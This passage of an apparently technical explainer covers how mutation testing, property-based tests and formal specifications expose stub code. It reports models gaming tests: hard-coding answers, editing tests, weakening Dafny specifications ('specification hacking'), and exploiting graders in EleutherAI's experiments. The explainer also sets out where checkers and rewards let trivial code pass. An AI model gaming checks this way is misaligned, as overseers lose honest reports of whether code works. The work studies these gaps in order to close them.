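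*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared a language model judge with held-out tests on programming problems where agents could easily hard-code answers or edit the tests. The judge identified unambiguous cases of cheating very well, and adding held-out tests improved detection only slightly. Those problems were far smaller than a database or a compiler, where a judge would have tens of thousands of lines to read.

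## How does mutation testing show that a stub would pass?

Mutation testing evaluates a test suite by running it on many mutants, which are copies of a correct program that each contain one deliberate fault. If the tests pass on a mutant that only returns a constant, they would also pass if a model submitted the same code. Benchmark makers can therefore learn whether a stub would pass before any model submits one. Some researchers have also begun to reward models for writing tests that fail on mutants.

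### Six faults in the list function

Richard Lipton described the idea in a 1971 student paper, and *Hints on Test Data Selection* (DeMillo, Lipton and Sayward, 1978) set out the reasoning that still underlies it. *An Analysis and Survey of the Development of Mutation Testing* (Jia and Harman) describes the standard procedure. The tester first makes sure the original program passes the suite. A tool then applies mutation operators, which are rules for small edits such as replacing `and` with `or`, and each edit produces one mutant. A test kills a mutant by failing on it, and a mutant survives if every test passes.

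Some mutants behave exactly like the original, so no test can kill them. The score leaves out these equivalent mutants. With M mutants, of which E are equivalent and the tests kill K,

mutation score = K / (M − E).

The table shows six mutants of the reference solution for `distinct_sorted`, none of them equivalent. The first four each change one expression, and the last two replace the whole body.

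| Change to the reference solution | Three original tests | `[1, 1]` | `[2, 1, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loop over `xs` instead of `sorted(xs)` | survives | survives | killed |
| Replace `x != out[-1]` with `True` | survives | killed | killed |
| Change `!=` to `==` | killed | killed | killed |
| Change `not out` to `out` | killed | killed | killed |
| Return `[]` | killed | killed | killed |
| Return `xs` | survives | killed | killed |

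The three original tests kill three of the six mutants, a score of 50%. One of the survivors is the stub `return xs`. A fourth test, which checks that `[1, 1]` becomes `[1]`, kills two more and raises the score to 83%. That test also brought branch coverage to 100% in the earlier example, but the mutant that never sorts still survives. A fifth test, which checks that `[2, 1, 2]` becomes `[1, 2]`, kills it.

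Coverage did not reveal that the fifth test was missing. A developer can see from the surviving mutant that the tests pass without `sorted`, and so knows to try an input that is out of order. The input `[2, 1, 2]` kills all six mutants by itself, because a program has to sort the list, drop a duplicate and keep two different elements to get it right.

### Replacing a whole function

Niedermayr, Juergens and Wagner (2016), in *Will My Tests Tell Me If I Break This Code?*, studied mutants that replace a method's whole body, a technique they called extreme mutation. If a Java method returns nothing, their tool deletes its body. If it returns a number, a string or a boolean, the tool makes two mutants that return different constants, such as 0 and 1. A method is pseudo-tested if the tests run it but still pass on all of its mutants, which means a stub could replace it without making any test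 fail.

One example is a small calculator class whose value starts at 0. The test adds 6 and checks that the result is even, which covers 100% of lines and branches. Deleting the body of `add` leaves the value at 0, which is also even, so the test still passes.

Niedermayr and colleagues mutated methods in 14 open-source Java projects. On average, 11% of the mutated methods were pseudo-tested in the six projects with unit tests, and 35% in the eight with system tests, which run the whole program and check the final result. In LittleProxy, a web proxy, the share was 71%. A system test runs many methods but checks few of their effects, so coverage is especially misleading for system tests. The tests for larger coding tasks, such as those in *SpecBench*, often run whole programs too.

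Vera-Pérez, Danglot and colleagues repeated the analysis on 21 Java projects in *A Comprehensive Study of Pseudo-tested Methods* (2018). They left out methods too simple to be worth testing, such as those that only return a stored value. Of the remaining 28,808 methods, 2,540 (9%) were pseudo-tested, and the share ranged from 1% to 46% by project. *Extreme mutation testing in practice* (2021) cites a separate study of 19 projects in which the median share was 10.1%.

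One pseudo-tested method in Apache Commons IO, a library for reading and writing data, was supposed to send the same data to two outputs, and the test checked that the outputs matched. When the method did nothing, both outputs were empty, so they still matched. In Apache Commons Codec, the test called a method on a list of name pairs but never checked the results. When the researchers added the missing check, they found that one of the pairs was wrong. Of the eight such problems they examined closely, seven came from what the tests checked, not from the inputs.

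The lead developers of three projects then reviewed 101 pseudo-tested methods and considered only 30 worth more tests. Many of the others produced debugging messages, contained automatically generated code or did something trivial. So a pseudo-tested rate of 9% does not mean that 9% of a project's important functions lack proper tests. But those developers were deciding how to spend their own time, and their colleagues had no reason to empty a working method, whereas a model in training can earn the same reward for leaving the method empty as for writing it.

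Extreme mutation also tries only a few stubs. For a method that returns an array, the tool used by Vera-Pérez and colleagues tries returning `null` (Java's marker for a missing value) and an empty array. For the list function, the equivalents are `return None` and `return []`. The three original tests kill both, so the function would not count as pseudo-tested, even though `return xs` passes. Published rates may therefore understate how many methods could be replaced by a stub that passes the tests. A benchmark maker can reduce this undercount by adding stubs that suit the task, such as one that returns its input.

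### Breaking the reference or breaking the submission

Grading the tests requires mutating the reference solution, because a submission may lack the code that the faults should go into. Suppose a model submits `return xs`. Two obvious mutants of that line are `return []` and `return None`, and the three original tests kill both, so the stub gets a mutation score of 100%. Like the stub's perfect coverage, this score reflects only the code that was submitted.

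A tester can disable part of a submission to find out whether the tested program relies on it. *Building to the Test* used this method to confirm that some demo apps ignored the library they were supposed to use. If the tests still pass, the program may not rely on the disabled part, or the suite may not check that feature. To rule out the second explanation, the tester can disable the same feature in the reference. If the tests then fail on the reference but not on the submission, the submission must be getting its results from somewhere else.

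A grader that sees only a results file calls for another variant, and Rajan's altered scientific results served as mutants of the output.

### How much does a benchmark's checker miss?

GPU kernels are small programs that run heavy numerical work on a graphics processor, such as multiplying matrices. KernelBench, a benchmark for models that write these kernels, runs each one on five random inputs and compares its output with that of a reference solution. Developers have also used this kind of check as a reward in reinforcement learning. *Measuring the Checker* (Du, Luu and colleagues, 2026) used mutants to measure how many faults the check misses.

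The official references rely on closed-source libraries, so Du and colleagues had a language model write an editable kernel for each of 188 problems. They kept only kernels that agreed with the official reference. Applying 124 mutation rules to these kernels produced 10,303 mutants. After they removed those that did not compile, duplicated another mutant or changed nothing, 8,253 remained.

A mutant counted as a proven fault only if the researchers had a witness, a valid input on which it gave a wrong answer. There were 7,384 of these, and the official check missed 1,248 of them, or 16.9%. The rate varied greatly with the kind of fault:

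| Kind of fault | Example | Proven faults | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Adding instead of subtracting | 3,349 | 8.7% |
| Indexing | Swapping rows and columns | 749 | 14.4% |
| Semantic | Choosing the wrong item in a tie | 858 | 14.9% |
| Boundary | Skipping the last few elements | 1,735 | 22.9% |
| Synchronisation | Not waiting for parallel work to finish | 400 | 27.8% |
| Precision | Storing a running total in too few bits | 271 | 78.6% |

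The check missed most of the precision faults because it allows for rounding error. It accepts an output ŷ in place of the correct value y if

|ŷ − y| ≤ 0.01 + 0.01|y|.

This allowance is far too large when the correct values are tiny. One problem is to compute softmax, a function that turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. The list has 393,216 elements, so the average share is about 0.0000025. A kernel that returns zero for every element is wrong by only that amount on average, about 1/4,000 of the error the check allows, and it passes every official trial.

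The random inputs hide other omissions. They all lie between 0 and 1, so a kernel can leave out ReLU, a step that replaces negative numbers with zero, without changing any result. Testing more inputs from the same range would not catch this.

### Harsher inputs can reject correct code

An obvious remedy is to test with larger and more varied numbers, but this can make the check reject correct kernels. Computers round the result of each addition, so two correct kernels that add the same numbers in different orders can get slightly different totals. The difference matters most when large positive and negative numbers nearly cancel. In a sum of 4,096 terms with mixed signs, multiplying the inputs by 300 pushed a correct kernel's result outside the tolerance.

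Du and colleagues rebuilt a published random-testing method from its description because its code was not available. Their version detected more faults than the official check but rejected correct kernels 107 times.

They also examined KernelBench-Verified, a stricter version of the benchmark that adds four kinds of hidden input and reduces the tolerance. It detected 8.5 percentage points more faults than the official check, 4.0 from the inputs and 4.5 from the tolerance. The new inputs change the size or sign of the numbers but never the dimensions of the data, so they cannot expose boundary faults that appear only when the data does not divide evenly into blocks.

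Du and colleagues used their record of which inputs killed which mutants to choose tests. For each problem, they repeatedly picked the input that killed the most remaining mutants. Two inputs per problem chosen this way killed 98.0% of the proven faults, compared with 83.1% for the five official inputs. When they chose inputs using half of each problem's mutants and scored them on the other half, the detection rate was 94.8%, so most of the improvement carried over to faults they hadn't used to choose the inputs.

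The record of missed faults also helped a language model write better tests. On 1,154 mutants that had survived every official input, random testing killed 21.6%. A model told only that the tests might miss subtle bugs killed 42.9%. When the prompt described the kinds of fault and the safe range of inputs, the model killed 61.0%, although this version had more attempts per problem. Showing the model specific mutants gave a lower figure, 57.3%, apparently because it wrote inputs too narrowly suited to those examples.

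Du and colleagues then applied the method to 48 complete neural networks, where the official check missed at least 17.3% of proven faults. For two other networks, the reference output differed from a higher-precision calculation by more than the tolerance, so the check isn't a fair test of any standard-precision kernel on those problems.

These percentages apply only to faults that the 124 rules can produce, so a kernel that passes the chosen inputs may be wrong in another way. In a small test of whether these faults are realistic, Du and colleagues had a model write 60 optimised kernels. Three were wrong. One did not compile, and the other two had faults of the kinds in the table.

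### Equivalent mutants and cost

Changing `x != out[-1]` to `x > out[-1]` in the list function produces an equivalent mutant. The loop visits the elements in ascending order, so an element that differs from the last entry must be greater than it. Counting this mutant with the other six would limit the score to 6/7, or 86%, however good the tests were. As Jia and Harman explain, no tool can identify every equivalent mutant, because no general procedure can decide whether two programs always behave alike.

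Du and colleagues counted a mutant only if they had a witness, meaning an input that exposes it. This keeps equivalent mutants out of the score, but it can also leave out real faults that nobody has yet found an input for. New inputs killed 431 mutants that had survived everything the researchers first tried, so survival is weak evidence that a mutant is equivalent.

Extreme mutation produces fewer equivalent mutants because it removes so much code. A tool can also skip methods that are already empty or return a constant. Java's `hashCode`, which computes a number that helps programs look up objects quickly, can still produce an equivalent mutant. The language allows every object to have the same number, so a stub that returns a constant is correct, though it makes lookups slower. Vera-Pérez and colleagues excluded `hashCode` for that reason.

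The other obstacle is computing time, because the tests may have to run again for every mutant. *Descartes* (Vera-Pérez, Monperrus and Baudry, 2018) compares ordinary and extreme mutation on the same Java projects. For Spoon, a library that analyses Java code, ordinary mutation produced 43,916 mutants and took almost 57 hours. Extreme mutation produced 4,713 and took less than two and a half hours.

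Testers can also use a random sample of the mutants. Jia and Harman cite experiments in which 10% of the mutants were only 16% less effective than the full set. For GPU kernels, the slowest step was compiling each mutant into a runnable program. This took about 200 seconds with the usual tools, so Du and colleagues would have needed 24 days to compile all their mutants one after another. A faster compiler took 84 milliseconds per mutant, or about 14 minutes in total.

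### Do small faults stand for large omissions?

Most mutation operators change a single symbol or line, while a stub leaves out nearly everything. Researchers thought small faults would be enough partly because of a 1970s assumption that programmers are competent, so a wrong program is usually close to a correct one. Budd, DeMillo and colleagues made this closeness an explicit condition in *Theoretical and Empirical Studies on Using Program Mutation* and excluded "pathological" programs from their definition of a reliable test. A stub written to pass the tests does not meet that condition.

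The other assumption is the coupling effect, which DeMillo and colleagues described in 1978. It holds that tests sensitive enough to catch simple errors will also catch many complex ones. Jia and Harman report experiments in which tests that killed every single-edit mutant also killed more than 99% of mutants with two or three edits. But those mutants were still small changes to a nearly correct program.

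Real bugs are a harder test for mutation testing. In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, Just, Jalali and colleagues (2014) collected 357 bugs that developers had fixed in five Java programs. They compared the test suites with and without the tests that exposed each bug. For 73% of the bugs, adding such a test also killed more mutants, so a developer who worked on the surviving mutants might have found the bug. Stronger or additional mutation operators could have helped with another 32 bugs. For the remaining 63, no obvious operator could produce a related mutant. Some of these bugs required developers to change a faulty algorithm, and a trivial implementation is more like a faulty algorithm than like a mistyped symbol.

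Other studies also give mixed support. Andrews (2005) found that mutants resembled real faults in programs with known bugs, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect. *How Closely are Common Mutation Operators Coupled to Real Faults?* (2023) used a stricter measure on 144 real faults and found a strongly coupled mutant for only about half of them.

Tests that kill every small mutant can still pass when a method is replaced by a stub. Vera-Pérez and colleagues found an example in jsoup, a library for reading web pages. Ordinary mutation of its `load` method produced 69 mutants, and the tests killed them all, yet the tests still passed when the researchers deleted the method's whole body. Every small fault made the program crash, which any test would notice, but the empty method caused no crash. Across the 21 projects, 63 pseudo-tested methods had a perfect ordinary mutation score,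 although about half of them had only one or two mutants.

The running example has a similar gap. The five tests kill all six mutants, but they also accept this program:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    return list(set(xs))
```

One faulty program removes duplicates but relies on Python happening to return small numbers in order, the same mistake ChatGPT made in a HumanEval task. No single small edit turns the reference solution into this program. The EvalPlus results for GPT-4 also suggest that tests can kill mutants but miss wrong programs, since the tests selected for killing mutants caught less than half of those that the full suite exposed.

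Extreme mutation alone can also miss faults. The *Descartes* comparison includes a method whose tests detected every constant stub but missed a small change to how the method handled the lowest possible number. A benchmark maker therefore needs both small mutants and whole-body stubs. Real wrong submissions, where they exist, add faults that neither technique would produce.

### Rewarding tests that kill mutants

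Researchers have also used mutants to train models that write tests. *MIST-RL* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) starts from CodeRM-8B, a model already trained to write tests. The new model writes tests one at a time and is rewarded for each test only if that test kills a mutant the earlier ones missed. It is penalized for a test that kills no new mutants, and the penalty grows as the suite gets longer.

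On HumanEval+, the version of HumanEval with the EvalPlus tests, the trained model's tests killed 74.0% of mutants, compared with 45.5% for CodeRM-8B. Its suites were shorter, averaging 6.1 tests instead of 7.6. When Zhu and colleagues rewarded every kill, including mutants that earlier tests had already killed, the rate fell to 65.1%. Without the penalty, the average suite grew to 14.2 tests.

In one task, a function had to decide whether rotating a list could sort it. A mutant skipped the rotation by one place. The tests from CodeRM-8B used lists that needed no rotation or a rotation by two, so they missed the fault. The trained model's tests included `[2, 1]`, which needs a rotation by one.

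The benefit was smaller when the tests were used to choose a correct program from ten attempts by another model. Using the new tests to choose succeeded on 48.8% of tasks, compared with 45.7% for CodeRM-8B and about 22.5% for a random choice. An improvement of 28.5 points in killing mutants brought only 3 points in choosing correct code. The new tests agreed with the known correct solution only about 75% of the time.

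The reward could discourage a test that would catch a stub. Suppose a model tests the list function with `[2, 1, 2]` first. That test kills all six mutants in the table, so a second test with `[3]` kills no new mutants and incurs a penalty. But the stub `return [1, 2]` passes the first test and would fail the second. The mutation operators in *MIST-RL* make small edits and never replace a whole body. If the mutants also included constant stubs like this one, the reward would favor keeping the second test.

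Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably*, trained one model to write both a repair and a test for it. A repair that passes the benchmark's own tests counts as correct and earns 3 points. The test earns points based on the share of wrong patches it detects, with a bonus for detecting them all. These include mutants of the model's own repair and failed repairs from its other attempts at the same issue. The model loses points if its test accepts a wrong repair or rejects a correct one. The other parts of the reward can together change the total by at most 2.6 points, so a correct repair always earns more than a wrong one.

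A wrong patch counts as detected only if an assertion in the test fails, not if the program crashes. Without this rule, a test could count as detecting mutants like those in jsoup without checking what the code does.

Mohsin and colleagues evaluated the model on 270 SWE-bench Verified issues left out of training. Before reinforcement learning, it fixed 35.2% of them on the first attempt. Rewarding only correct repairs raised this to 39.6%, and the full method raised it to 43.0%. The tests improved more. Of the repairs that passed them, 26.8% were correct before reinforcement learning, 28.5% after rewarding only correct repairs, and 41.7% after the full method, which still left more than half of them wrong.

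The trained model's tests were better at catching familiar mutants than other wrong code:

| Source of the wrong code | Share rejected |
|---|---|
| Mutation operators used in training | 91.0% |
| Mutation operators left out of training | 84.0% |
| A different model that wrote faulty variants | 79.0% |
| Real failed repairs from other models | 74.0% |

The tests also rejected 22% of correct alternative repairs. In a separate experiment, Mohsin and colleagues penalised individual assertions that failed on correct code, and the rejection rate fell to 16%.

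The training can also miss stubs because it uses the benchmark's own tests to identify wrong patches. It counts a stub that passes those tests as a correct repair, so it penalises the model for writing a test that rejects the stub.

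## What do property-based tests catch, and what slips past them?

A property-based test checks, on many generated inputs, a rule that must hold for every valid input. A stub that passes three hand-picked examples usually fails such a test almost at once. Wrong code can still pass if the rule is too weak or the generator rarely produces inputs that trigger the bug. Models can now write property-based tests that find real bugs, but many of the failures these tests report are false alarms.

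### Generators, properties and shrinking

Claessen and Hughes's *QuickCheck* (2000) described a tool for testing Haskell programs. The programmer writes each property as an ordinary function, and QuickCheck runs it on many random inputs. Programmers can also write their own generators and inspect the distribution of the test data. Hypothesis brought the method to Python in 2015, as its creator recounts in Increment's *In praise of property-based testing* (2019).

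Naziri, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests*, divide such a test into two parts. A generator produces inputs, and an oracle decides whether the program's output is acceptable. If pre(x) means that x is a valid input to a program f, and P is the property, the test tries to establish that

for every x, if pre(x) holds, then P(x, f(x)) holds.

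There are usually too many inputs to try them all, so Hypothesis draws 100 by default. When one fails, Hypothesis tries to shrink it by searching for a smaller input that still fails.

Two properties are enough for the list function. The output must be strictly increasing, and it must have the same set of elements as the input:

```python
@given(st.lists(st.integers()))
def test_distinct_sorted(xs):
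    ys = distinct_sorted(xs)
    assert all(a < b for a, b in zip(ys, ys[1:]))
    assert set(ys) == set(xs)
```

The `@given` line is the generator, and the two assertions are the oracle. A set of numbers has only one strictly increasing order, so a function that satisfies both properties on every list, and leaves its input unchanged, must be correct.

Suppose the generator draws lists of five digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 equally likely. The stub `return xs` gives the right answer only if the list is already strictly increasing. There are 252 ways to choose five different digits and one increasing order for each choice, so this happens for 252 of the 100,000 possible lists. The same counting works for other wrong programs:

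| Program | Lists it gets right, out of 100,000 | Chance that one list exposes it |
|---|---|---|
| `return xs` | 252 | 99.7% |
| Drops neighbouring duplicates but never sorts | 2,002 | 98.0% |
| `return sorted(xs)` | 30,240 | 69.8% |

In the earlier example, the program that never sorts passed a suite with full branch coverage. Even `return sorted(xs)` would pass tests on ten random lists less than once in 100,000 attempts. For `return xs`, Hypothesis would typically shrink the failing input to `[0, 0]`, which shows that the duplicate check is missing.

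### Rules that a stub can satisfy

These results depend on having both properties. Weaker combinations accept programs that do almost nothing:

| Property checked | `return []` | Return only the smallest element | `return xs` | `return sorted(xs)` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output is strictly increasing | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Also, every output element occurs in the input | passes | passes | fails | fails |
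| Also, the output is empty only if the input is | fails | passes | fails | fails |
| Same set of elements, with no rule about order | fails | fails | passes | passes |
| Strictly increasing, with the same set of elements | fails | fails | fails | fails |

If a property-based test of a sorting function checks only that the output is in order and that every output element occurs in the input, `return []` passes, because an empty list has no elements that could break either rule. More random inputs would not help, since `return []` passes on all of them. Excluding it requires also checking that every input element occurs in the output.

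Published examples contain similar gaps. Naziri and colleagues show a quicksort test that checks only the order of the output, and point out that it would accept an implementation that drops elements. The introductory example in the Hypothesis documentation also compares the sets of elements before and after sorting, but a set ignores repeats, so this test accepts a sort that removes duplicates.

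*PBT-Bench* (Jing, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a quicksort with that bug, which drops every element equal to the one it uses to split the list. Its test catches the bug by comparing how many times each element occurs. The same quicksort would be a correct solution to `distinct_sorted`. Whether a property is strong enough therefore depends on the task, and a property copied from a similar task may be too weak or wrong.

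### Faults that the generator rarely reaches

A strong property still has to meet an input that exposes the fault. If code is wrong on a fraction f of generated inputs, n independent cases all miss the fault with probability

(1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of inputs that expose the fault | Detected by 100 cases | Cases needed for 95% detection |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 99.997% | 29 |
| 1% | 63.4% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 2,995 |

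The value of f depends on the generator as well as the code. On lists of five random digits, `return sorted(xs)` fails 69.8% of the time. If the generator draws each element uniformly from a million numbers, a list of five contains a duplicate only about once in 100,000 times, and 100 cases have about a 0.1% chance of exposing the stub. Hypothesis does better because it is designed to try edge cases rather than sample uniformly.

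Some generators can never produce an input that exposes a fault. In the standard version of Python, `list(set(xs))` doesn't sort, but it always returns whole numbers from 0 to 7 in ascending order, so a generator limited to this range would never reveal the missing sort. The list `[8, 1]` does, because it comes back unchanged.

Filters can hide faults too. Hypothesis's `assume` function discards any input that doesn't meet a condition. If a tester assumes that the list has no duplicates, `return sorted(xs)` will pass.

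Jing and colleagues found that models often write property-based tests that leave out the inputs needed to expose a bug. The researchers planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries, choosing bugs that the libraries' own tests missed and that ordinary random inputs would rarely trigger. Models had to work out the properties from the documentation and write Hypothesis tests. In a sample of bugs the models missed, 31% were missed because `assume` filtered out the inputs that would have triggered them, and another 31% because the generator used the wrong range.

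### Comparing one run with another

Testers often can't write a rule that determines the answer, but they can compare the program's output with something else, most simply the output of a reference solution. For the list function, the test could require the output to equal `sorted(set(xs))`, which rejects any program that gives a wrong answer on a generated input. This works only if the reference is right, and some of HumanEval's reference solutions were wrong. The comparison can also reject valid answers when the task allows more than one.

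The comparison can also be between two functions in the same program. One test in the study by Naziri and colleagues covered `nth_value`, a PostgreSQL function that returns the value in a chosen row of a range. The test used another database function to list all the values in the range, then compared the value in the chosen row with the result of `nth_value`. This revealed a disagreement between the two functions. But the test discarded any query that the server rejected, so it could not detect a server that wrongly rejected valid queries.

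A round-trip property requires that an operation followed by its inverse returns the original value. For example, decoding an encoded file should give back the file. A model that writes both functions can make each return its input unchanged and still pass, because the test checks only that the original value comes back. The DeepSWE submission that kept an index in memory instead of storing it would pass a round-trip test for the same reason, as long as the program stayed open.

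Metamorphic properties relate the outputs for two related inputs. Reversing a list should not change the result of `distinct_sorted`:

`distinct_sorted(xs) == distinct_sorted(xs[::-1])`

This rule rejects `return xs` but accepts `return sorted(xs)`. It also accepts `return []`, as does any rule that only requires two outputs to be equal, because that function returns the same value for every input. Such rules are still useful when no single answer is correct. For example, Naziri and colleagues describe tests for language model serving software that check that a response doesn't change when the server handles other requests at the same time.

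### Expected values that move with the fault

A comparison is worthless if the code being tested supplies both sides of it. The test for `distinct_sorted` given above has this weakness. It accepts the following program on every input:

```python
def distinct_sorted(xs):
    xs.clear()
    return []
```

The function empties the caller's list, so both sets are empty when the test compares them. Saving `set(xs)` before calling the function lets the test catch this.

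Canedo (2026), in *Oracles That Cannot Fail*, measured the effect of such mistakes in an air traffic control simulator. Aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped holding pattern, whose width depends on their speed. One mutant lowered the speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the pattern 24% too narrow. The property-based test allowed an error of only 6%, but the mutant passed because the test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own turn-radius function, at the same wrong speed.

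Canedo then took the expected width from published flight procedures, without changing the simulator. The tests caught 8 more of the 46 mutants in that part of the program. Full coverage would not have revealed the problem, because the faulty code ran and affected the value the test checked.

### Do they catch more than ordinary tests?

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, ran mutation testing on 40 projects that use Hypothesis. On average, each property-based test caught about 50 times as many mutants as a unit test, though one property-based test normally runs the code on many inputs.

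Unit tests still caught more in total. Canedo reports that, of the 1,610 mutants that either kind of test detected in the study, unit tests caught 1,365 and property-based tests caught 467. So 245 mutants were caught only by property-based tests, and 1,143 only by unit tests. Property-based tests added much less in the flight simulator, where Canedo's 12 property suites caught just 3 of 366 mutants that the handwritten tests had missed, while the handwritten tests caught 64 that the property suites missed. Canedo wrote both sets of tests, and these results come from one program.

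Running the same tests for longer would have helped little in Ravi and Coblenz's projects. Of the mutants that property-based tests found, 76% turned up within the first 20 inputs. The mutants they missed presumably needed a different property or generator.

Ravi and Coblenz also found that three kinds of property-based test were over 19 times as effective as the others at catching mutants. These tests look for exceptions, check types, or check whether a collection contains an element. The first two do little to catch stubs, because a stub like `return []` raises no exception and has the right type. As in the jsoup example, a test that catches many small mutants can still pass on a stub.

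### Properties written by models

Early models struggled to write property-based tests that ran. Naziri and colleagues cite an evaluation of Proptest-AI, a tool that gives a model one function's documentation and asks it for tests. In the best configuration, which used GPT-4, only 41.74% of the tests ran without an error and passed on established Python libraries.

Agentic-PBT, a later tool, has a coding agent read the source code, run its own tests and revise any that seem to have raised a false alarm. Using Claude Opus 4.1 on 100 Python packages, it reported 984 likely bugs. Its developers reviewed 50 of the higher-ranked reports and judged 28 to be real.

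Naziri and colleagues tried both tools with Claude Opus 5 on ten programs, including databases and compilers. They examined 30 test failures from each tool and looked for real faults in the programs:

| Tool | Different failures | Real faults in a sample of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic-PBT | 627 | 9 (30%) |
| Proptest-AI | 1,298 | 4 (13%) |

The samples are too small to establish that one tool is more accurate. The other failures came from tests with wrong expectations, including expectations about behaviour that the documentation did not specify. These figures cover only failures, so they don't give the share of all model-written properties that are false.

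Few of the properties were trivial, checking only that nothing crashed. Naziri and colleagues classified 500 of Agentic-PBT's tests by their main check, using two language models and a human to settle disagreements, and put 1.5% in that group. About 41% compared the output with another run or another implementation. In a larger search for bugs, the team reported 180 to the programs' maintainers, who had confirmed 109. Of the 180, 156 were wrong results, which a test that looked only for crashes would have missed.

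Properties can be weak even when few of the checks are trivial. *PBT-Bench* comes closer to measuring strength because its bugs are known in advance. When told to write Hypothesis tests for everything the documentation promised, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 83.4% of the bugs and Grok 4.1 Fast found 42.1%. Claude Opus 4.8 found 81.2% with the same instructions but 39.3% when asked more generally for a test that fails, largely because it stopped after finding one bug. Newer models may do better, although the benchmark excluded problems that two of the tested models solved completely.

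*Can Large Language Models Write Good Property-Based Tests?* (2023) describes a way to check whether a test covers a property, one property at a time. A language model writes several versions of the function that break the property, and the property counts as covered if the test fails on at least one of them. For the rule that `distinct_sorted` must keep every element, an obvious broken version would be `return []`. These versions are written to violate what the function is supposed to do, whereas ordinary mutation makes small edits to the code.

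### Properties in repair and training

Automatic repair tools needed stronger checks, since GenProg and similar tools had produced patches that passed tests by deleting features. Applis, Panichella and colleagues built PropR, a repair tool for Haskell that requires patches to satisfy QuickCheck properties as well as unit tests. The properties can reject a patch that works only on the tested examples if they cover the behaviour the patch removed.

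*Option-GRPO* (2026) uses property-based tests instead of handwritten test cases in the training reward for models learning to write code with unfamiliar software libraries. Code that fails with a runtime error earns 0.3, code that runs but returns nothing earns 0.5, and code that returns the expected type earns 0.7. Code must pass the property-based tests to earn the full 1.0. A program generates these tests from the library's type annotations and from assertions in its source code. They check properties such as types, the shape of the data and whether repeated runs agree.

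A scheme like this would give `return []` at least 0.7 on the list task. The stub would also pass any test of types or repeatability, so it would get the full 1.0 unless it failed an extracted assertion or an edge case. In its last phase, *Option-GRPO* adds an agreement bonus proportional to the share of attempts at the same task that produce the same output. If six of eight attempts returned `[]` and one was correct, that share would be 6/8 for each stub and 1/8 for the correct program. The design carries this risk, but the paper does not report it happening in the experiments.

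### Proofs of weak specifications

Formal verification removes the problem of rare inputs. In the programming language Dafny, a programmer writes a specification next to the code, and a verifier tries to prove that the code meets it for every allowed input. But the proof covers only what the specification requires. If the specification for `distinct_sorted` required only a strictly increasing output, the verifier would prove `return []` correct.

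Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications in three languages and had models write code with proofs. A handful of the specifications had trivial solutions. Some had lost requirements when a language model translated them between languages, and others had never fully captured the written description of the task. In a manual check of successful solutions, about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations of the originals. The researchers did not consider the trivial solutions cheating, since the models had solved the task as written.

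If training rewards a model for code that passes a verifier, a weak specification lets trivial code earn the reward. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a thesis on training models with Dafny's verifier, notes that a program can meet a specification that isn't the intended one. The thesis counts a proof as a hack if the model weakened the specification. A grader can block that by comparing the submitted specification with the original, but the comparison won't catch a specification that was weak from the start. After "specification hacking" was discovered, the training project adopted a harder, filtered set of tasks.

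When the model writes the specification, it can write one that is easy to prove. *SpecRL* (2026) gives no reward for empty conditions such as `ensures true`, which any program satisfies. Without that rule, an empty specification could get a higher reward than a serious attempt whose proof failed, so training would favour empty specifications.

Banning empty conditions removes only the most obvious cases. *Re:Form* (2025) analysed 115 failures by a model trained to write Dafny specifications. Only 4 specifications were trivial, 60 were too weak, and 51 could not be verified. Many of the weak ones passed the verifier and failed only when compared with a reference specification.

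*VERINA* (2025) tests a specification by checking whether it rejects wrong answers. In one case, a model wrote a rule for a string of digits that checked the digits but did not forbid leading zeros, so it accepted a wrong answer. The same check works for properties and needs no generator. For the input `[2, 1, 2]`, a tester can propose the outputs `[]`, `[1]`, `[2, 1, 2]` and `[1, 2, 2]`. If the property accepts one of them, a stub or trivial implementation that returns it would pass.

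## Do stronger tests and reviewers change what a model learns?

A stronger check may catch stubs without training a model to stop writing them. Whether training with the check reduces the number of wrong solutions that pass also depends on how often honest attempts succeed, how often the model tries a shortcut, and how much reward it loses when the check catches one.

Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of the stubs that a thin test suite would accept, so a stub's chance of earning reward, s, falls from 1 to 0.1. Training favours stubs whenever s is greater than q, the pass rate of honest attempts. If q is 0.3, the reviewer reverses the incentive and stubs become rarer. If q is 0.05, a stub still earns twice as much on average as an honest attempt, so training makes stubs more common. If the model almost never writes stubs, even a perfect reviewer changes very little. Added tests can also lower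 q by rejecting correct code. Most of the first repair tests that a model wrote for Rajan did this.

### Exploits that models were slow to learn

In its reinforcement learning experiments, EleutherAI measured how much reward a model earned without solving the problem by comparing scores from an exploitable grader with those from a secure one. In the training run it published as an example, this gap grew about five times more slowly than the reward, even though the problem descriptions contained hints about each exploit, disguised as specifications, logs or error messages. Changing the training settings, the mixture of exploits or the number of attempts made little difference.

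Part of the gap came from genuine attempts that were faulty but passed the graders' weak tests. In a later experiment, the smallest model, Qwen 3 4B, did well on the "inadequate test coverage" exploit because its genuine attempts often missed edge cases. This finding is the work's closest match to partial implementations, and it shows that a model can earn reward for wrong code without looking for a loophole.

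After training on examples of exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B each found about 35% of the unfamiliar exploits when told to look for them. Without that instruction, GPT-OSS still used exploits in about 25% of cases, but Qwen did so in fewer than 5%. EleutherAI suspects that Qwen models learned exploits so slowly because they rarely use them without being told to. EleutherAI did not train a second group of models on the secure grader, so the experiments don't show what a stronger check would have changed.

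### The same training with weak and strong tests

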